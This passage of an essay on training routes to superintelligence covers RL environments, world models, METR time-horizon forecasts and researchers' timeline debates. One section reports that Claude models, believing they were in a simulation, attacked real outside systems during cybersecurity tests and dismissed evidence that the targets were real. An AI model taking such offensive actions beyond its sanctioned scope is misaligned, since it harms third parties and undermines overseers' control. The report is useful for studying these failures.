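DeepMind hopes to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of such worlds. It has tested Genie 3 by giving SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional games, goals to reach in generated worlds. The test shows that an agent can act in these worlds, but premise 5 requires that practice in them makes the agent better elsewhere, which the test didn't measure. heise online's *Genie 3* lists other limits of the model: agents could perform only a restricted range of actions, interactions between several agents needed more research, and real places could not be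 reproduced accurately. A robot that practised in an inaccurate version of a particular kitchen might learn to reach for the wrong cupboard.

### Agents trained inside learned worlds

The Dreamer agents let researchers measure transfer, because they practise in a learned model of an environment and then act in the environment itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, practised by RL only inside this model. In the real game, it sometimes found diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It was the first agent to do this without practising in the game.

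Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of its attempts, though it made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step toward them, in 29%. The experiment shows that an agent can learn very long tasks inside a learned world, but not yet reliably. Minecraft is also a program with fixed rules, and the recordings covered the skills the agent needed. The physical world is harder in both respects. Checking world models against physical reality is among the open problems that He and Xu list for the field.

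An earlier version of Dreamer trained on a real four-legged robot, which learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour. Dreamer built its world model from the robot's own experience and practised in the model between movements. Because the robot kept supplying new data, this method was closer to the simulators that Sutton and Javed recommend agents build for themselves than to training done entirely in advance.

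### Language models as environments

*ZeroSearch* (Sun et al., 2025) used RL to train agents in an environment where a language model simulated a search engine. The agent sent queries to this model, which responded with invented documents. When tested with a real search engine, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on real searches if the simulating model had 7 billion parameters, and better if it had 14 billion. This also saved the cost of hundreds of thousands of real searches.

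A search engine is relatively easy for a language model to simulate, because each result hardly depends on earlier queries and the model has little to keep track of. Language models are better suited to simulating a person who uses software. Awadallah and colleagues built their copies of websites as ordinary programs with databases, and had a language model play the user, who answered the agent's questions and sometimes made a further request afterwards. Real users might have replied differently.

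### Odyssey's claim about environments

The strongest claims for learned simulators come from people who build them. In *Our Path to Superintelligence*, written for the world-model company Odyssey, Cameron (2026) argues that an environment limits how much intelligence can develop in it. He compares today's training environments to a world in which no civilisation could discover an energy source beyond fire. Games and hand-built environments stay the same as the agent improves, whereas a world model could keep changing and present new challenges. Odyssey plans to offer such worlds as "Experience-as-a-Service", so it would profit if developers accepted the argument.

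The claim is partly right. An agent stops learning once it has mastered every task, and no agent could discover quantum mechanics in a simulator built on Newton's laws. But a learned world would let agents learn more only if what it adds is true, or at least useful. If a world model includes a source of energy that doesn't exist, an agent trained in it can learn false physics.

Odyssey's PROWL-1 system is a partial answer. An RL agent searches for situations that the world model predicts badly, and these become new training data. As the model improves, only a better agent can find its remaining mistakes. This resembles the game between a policy and a simulator that Dann and colleagues proposed. In PROWL-1, however, the agent explores existing video games, which immediately show what the model should have predicted. In chemistry or medicine, someone would have to run an experiment to find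 out. Cameron's argument is therefore a good reason to want environments that grow with the agent, but it doesn't answer Lee's objection that the data have to come first.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

A system can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In its first account, in July, Anthropic said the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

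By September, a closer investigation had led Anthropic to a less innocent conclusion, that the models were reckless in pursuing their task and tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

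Anthropic did not find a single root cause in its training. The same biased reasoning appeared in some RL attempts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding environments designed to improve the models' behaviour reduced it. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated. They were correct, so the test can't establish what they would do in a real situation.

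## The case for slower progress and for other routes

Anthropic made its models less reckless partly by adding environments, and developers hope that better environments will improve models in many other ways. Some researchers share that hope but expect only steady progress. Others think a different method will lead to superintelligence first.

### Better environments as part of the trend

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In Redwood's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), he argued that better RL environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024. Anyone who extends that trend is therefore assuming that environments will keep improving. He was answering people who said that companies had so far scaled up RL on poor environments, and that models would leap ahead once the companies got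 good ones.

Greenblatt sees a smooth trend as the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks huge to the people who made it. If such advances ran out, progress would fall below the trend. He counts perhaps two advances in 20 years that were large enough to break the trend. One was deep learning at scale, which began with the image-recognition program AlexNet. The other, of which he is less certain, was generative pretraining, which began with GPT-1. He thinks RL made 2025 somewhat faster than usual but doesn't count it as a third such advance.

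He also answered several objections. Even if companies had neglected the quality of environments until recently, they could improve it only by taking people and money from other work that was nearly as useful. Even if they had been making mistakes in their largest training runs, fixing the mistakes would improve computing efficiency at most fourfold, equivalent to about half a year of progress. If models started to build environments themselves, the effect would come gradually, because models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that building good ones alone would require a model that succeeds 80% of the time on 24-hour tasks, which he expected in about three years.

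Greenblatt's best evidence for slower progress was that RL had not produced an expected jump in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled fairly good reasons to think that RL could take models to eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025, but GPT-5 managed a little over two hours. Companies had scaled up RL greatly, but progress had been only perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

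Greenblatt extrapolated that, even on the ordinary trend, AI agents would within three years complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

### Task length since 2025

The forecast uses a measure from METR called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

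GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 73 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, 6.2 doublings take 3.6, 3.1 and 2.3 years, so his three-year figure corresponds to roughly the pace of 2024.

Measured progress has been faster. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called that much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 for Opus 4.5, which was two and a half months older. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's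 chart at four months. At that rate, an agent would reach a horizon of one working month around May 2027, more than a year ahead of Greenblatt's forecast.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, though. METR had few tasks that long, and its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the 2025 pace, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 5.8 hours by then, so the result fits both the old trend and a much steeper one. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

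Outside analysts have checked the method. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the chart's early growth was easy for this reason, but GPT-5 was already past that range.

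In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the chart greatly overstates what agents can do at work. He used an index of benchmark scores to estimate how METR would have rated the best models on 1 September, and got 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for research inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he matched each company's figure with the benchmark scores of the same model, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

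Part of this gap comes from requiring 80% success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, so their horizon at 50% success is probably a few hours. Some real requests may also be impossible to complete as written. If 15% of tasks are like that, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. Greenblatt's forecast seems to be coming true early for the tidy tasks it covers, but agents remain far from doing a month of ordinary research.

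### Judgement and generalisation

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not arrived by 2036 and no war or ban was to blame.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, argued that models' weakest skills limit how much they speed up research. A model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because its poor judgement and failure to check itself slow the rest of the work. He also described a cycle in which each new model looks like AGI to its first users but starts to feel dumb after about a month. That cycle may repeat more often than people expect.

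METR's November tests fit this account. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Udinmwen's report on OpenAI shows similar unevenness within engineering. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

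Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, described a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a sim-to-real gap blocks everything else. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice, and because it would require that nobody solves continual learning. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, said the answer depends on how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the distance is large, scaling up the recipe could stall well short of what is possible.

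Patel had asked all three to imagine failure, so their answers describe risks rather than what they expect. But the same risks apply to premises 4 and 5.

### Naam's case against runaway progress

AI systems already help build their successors, and some people expect this feedback loop to accelerate, with each generation building a better one in less time. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

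In a simplified version, suppose an improvement of one unit in AI lets it contribute a further r units, which contribute r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), so with an r of 0.1 or 0.2, an initial gain of one unit grows to a total of 1.11 or 1.25 units. AI assistance still speeds up research in this case, but people and computing power have to keep supplying new gains. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

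Naam thinks the loop is weak, mainly because progress gets harder. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and keeping the same pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He also argued in September 2026 that nobody could see signs of acceleration, but METR reported such signs at Anthropic six weeks later, which weakens that argument.

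### Experiments that take real time

The speed of the loop also depends on its generation time, the time it takes to go around once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If the first takes six months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. But training and testing take time. If no generation can take less than a month, progress settles at one doubling a month. That rules out an infinite explosion, but 12 monthly doublings would still multiply capability by 4,096 in a year. A minimum generation time therefore keeps progress slow only if that minimum is long.

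The need for real-world testing will probably slow progress in many fields. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss agents that drive cars or book travel. Developers have to wait for such agents to fail in real conditions to find out what goes wrong, and many people don't want to be the test subjects. AI research has less of this problem than driving or medicine, since most of its experiments run on computers. A system could therefore become a superhuman AI researcher long before it surpassed people at nearly all intellectual work.

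Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also doubts that automating tasks will speed up AI research very much. Many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much their users have gained. He expects that AI will take over anything people can specify as a task, and that the hard-to-define work between tasks, which people will still do, will limit how fast research moves.

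### Forecasts of a breakthrough in 2027

Several forecasters revised their predictions in the opposite direction in November 2026, after a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

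The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI is now progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it has historically. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as a system that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

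In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) similarly infers from a naive extrapolation that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Agents complete half of month-long, easily checked tasks | About September 2028 |
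| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI beats people at every job | About 2033 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | By March 2028 (the company's goal) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

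The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on the twofold speed-up. Estimates of that speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. Using 1.4 instead of 2, the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of 1.3 rather than 1.7. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, which appeared two weeks before the company's planned stock-market listing.

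Both sides also use Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and project a superhuman researcher in late 2027. Narayanan, apparently looking at the same chart, notes that the highest level of automation is still at 0% and expects no sudden change when the level below it nears 100%. They disagree about whether AI's judgement will improve as its other abilities do. METR's failed test designs support Narayanan's view for now, but another year of progress at the current speed could change that.

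The METR study partly supports Greenblatt's 2025 argument. Progress has been faster than his trend, but METR attributes this mainly to AI doing AI research, an exception he had allowed for. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, and better environments could have been one of them.

### Larger pretraining runs

The most familiar alternative to more RL is to pretrain bigger models on more data. Kourabi and Patel found that Google has gained the most from this approach. The main attraction of pretraining is its predictability. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writes that pretraining followed a clean trend over many orders of magnitude of compute, but that he knew of no well-fitted public trend for RL. However, Khatri and colleagues had published fitted curves for RL in October 2025.

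Pretraining reduces prediction error steadily but slowly as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Small reductions in error have brought large gains in ability, but each takes ten times as much compute as the last. Ilya Sutskever expects another hundredfold increase to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. The supply of good human text is also running short.

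Larger pretraining runs complement RL. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better-pretrained models gained more from each increase in RL compute. Pretraining alone also trains a model to imitate people and does little to push it beyond their abilities. Larger runs could therefore contribute more than RL to the next generation of models, but they seem unlikely to lead to superintelligence without RL or something like it.

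### Continual learning

Today's models change after training only when their developers release updates. A system with continual learning would keep what it learned on the job, much as a new employee does. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way. Under their big world hypothesis, no amount of training in advance can cover everything an agent will encounter.

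Neural networks are bad at learning continually. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), by Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and others, trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then two other kinds, and so on for 2,000 tasks. Its accuracy dropped from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a far simpler linear network. The network had gradually lost its ability to learn. The researchers restored that ability by resetting a small share of the least-used units throughout training. This is good evidence that ordinary training needs changing, though the networks were tiny compared with language models. Networks also tend to forget old things as they learn new ones, which is a separate problem.

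Oak Lab's approach keeps RL but drops the separate training phase. Its agents would learn from the consequences of their actions in the real world and build their own simulators to help them plan. If it succeeds, the main route to superintelligence could still be RL, but not RL in environments that companies build beforehand.

Cursor already has a cruder version. It can retrain its model on users' reactions every five hours, but all users share the updated model, and it doesn't learn any one company's habits. Patel, who expects continual learning to drive most progress beyond AGI, thinks it will arrive in steps like these. In December 2025 he guessed that companies would release something they called continual learning within a year, and that matching people at it would take another 5 to 10 years. Millidge suggested to him that specialised agents might learn on separate jobs and bring their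 lessons back to one central model. Patel expects diminishing returns from that too, because the first thousand consulting agents would learn much more than the next thousand.

### World models learned from video and sensors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to found the company Advanced Machine Intelligence. He has long argued that text conveys too little about the physical world, and that machines should learn how it works from video and other sensory data, as animals and infants do.

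Video generators such as Genie predict every pixel of the next frame. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts only a compressed description of what comes next. If a car drives past a tree, the system should predict where the car will be, and can ignore how each leaf will move. To act, it works as follows:

1. It turns the present scene and a picture of the goal into compressed descriptions.
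2. It predicts where each of many possible sequences of actions would lead.
3. It picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal and carries out the first action.
4. It looks again and makes a new plan.

The best evidence comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mido Assran, Adrien Bardes and colleagues pretrained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained it further on under 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories used the model to pick up objects and put them where a picture showed, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. They did this without practising there or receiving any reward for the task. However, moving a cup across a table takes only a short plan, and nobody has shown that the method works for abstract problems such as writing a contract.

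Planning with a learned world model comes closest to replacing RL. LeCun, who prefers it to trial and error, once compared intelligence to a cake on which RL is only the cherry. He would use RL only when a plan doesn't work out as predicted, to correct the model or the system's estimate of how good a situation is. Others combine learned models and RL more evenly. The Dreamer agents practise by RL inside a learned model, so progress on world models could also supply better environments for the RL-centred route that LeCun rejects.

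### New learning principles

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is looking for a way to make models generalise as well as people do. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview of November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that research had become decisive again. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, and planned for it to keep learning after release.

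Sutskever's best evidence is that people learn new skills from very few examples. That proves a better method exists but doesn't show what it is, and Sutskever wouldn't describe his. His company has raised about $3 billion without publishing results that outsiders could test.

One of Sutskever's hints concerns RL itself. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake at once, without finishing the game. Sutskever thinks human emotions may play a similar part, letting people judge early whether a course of action is going well. In RL, the value model does this, but GRPO leaves it out. A much better value model would ease the problem of having one score for thousands of actions. So if Sutskever finds a new principle, it might be a more efficient kind of RL.

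### AI that automates AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies hope that AI will find the next method itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

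This route depends directly on RL in simulated environments. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, recorded in August 2026, Greenblatt described how the training could work. A model would get eight chips and have to train a small language model to a given prediction error as fast as it can. In other environments, it would have to train an image classifier or implement a particular idea. Each environment would take little compute to run and be easy to grade.

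Greenblatt thinks AI research suits RL better than mathematics does in one respect. It's often impossible to tell whether a half-finished proof is close to success, whereas a researcher who wants to halve training time can see a 20% improvement. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with each other. He expects the skills to carry over well, though not perfectly, from small models to large ones. His median guess is that once AI matches the top human researchers, a single year will bring four or five years' worth of progress.

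Patel doubted that small, gradable experiments would teach a model to come up with ideas like scaling laws, which gave researchers a new way to plan their work. He said AI has proved many theorems but hasn't founded a field like group theory. Greenblatt replied that founding group theory is one of the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that models are gradually approaching such work. He also considers machine learning a shallower subject than mathematics, where good intuitions about messy details matter more than deep abstractions.

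Computing power is another obstacle. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in training, and Greenblatt thinks Claude Mythos 5 used a little over 1,000 times as many. Companies can't build 1,000 times as many chips in a year, so repeating that jump in a year would require automated researchers to make training roughly 1,000 times as efficient. Patel noted that many people were trying to make models reason in 2022, but the method worked only after much more compute became available. Greenblatt accepts that compute can make up for bugs and poor settings, but he thinks much more skilled labour would also help, because a good part of the delay came from getting those details right.

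### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel argued against RL in built environments. If continual learning will soon let models learn on the job, he said, rehearsing skills such as using a browser or Excel is pointless, and if it won't, AGI isn't near. People don't have to practise in advance with every program they may ever use.

Patel gave the example of a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel objected that her next small task would need another training run, as would the same task in a laboratory that prepares its slides differently. He argued that people are valuable because they can pick up hundreds of such skills from a little explanation and experience. He quotes a related argument by Millidge, who compared paying experts to produce examples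 and environments to building the expert systems of earlier decades, when developers tried to write down specialists' knowledge by hand. Millidge took the need for so much help as a sign that models still lack the core of human learning.

One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel agrees for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on the particular company and its circumstances.

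The more ambitious reply is that the rehearsed skills only have to produce an AI researcher good enough to solve continual learning, and millions of copies could then work on the problem. Patel found this very implausible. People have worked on learning for most of a century, and he didn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn would succeed where they had failed. He also thought the companies' own behaviour was evidence against it, since they train models to make good PowerPoint slides, which AI research doesn't require.

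That last point is weak, because slides bring in revenue, and the revenue pays for research. The dilemma also assumes that learning on the job is either coming soon or far off. Patel expects it to improve gradually over 5 to 10 years, and rehearsal would remain useful for much of that time. His strongest objection, that a poor learner couldn't discover how to learn, is weaker now than when he made it. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and they did so without learning as a child does. By August, Patel was citing the progress in mathematics himself, and he said Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that several years of progress could fit into one.

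In the same conversation, Patel described an environment that could test this. A model would have to train, by any method, a smaller model that gets better each time it plays the same video game. The score would measure continual learning directly, and RL could reward a model for inventing a way to achieve it. A method that works on one game might still fail at office work, which has no score.
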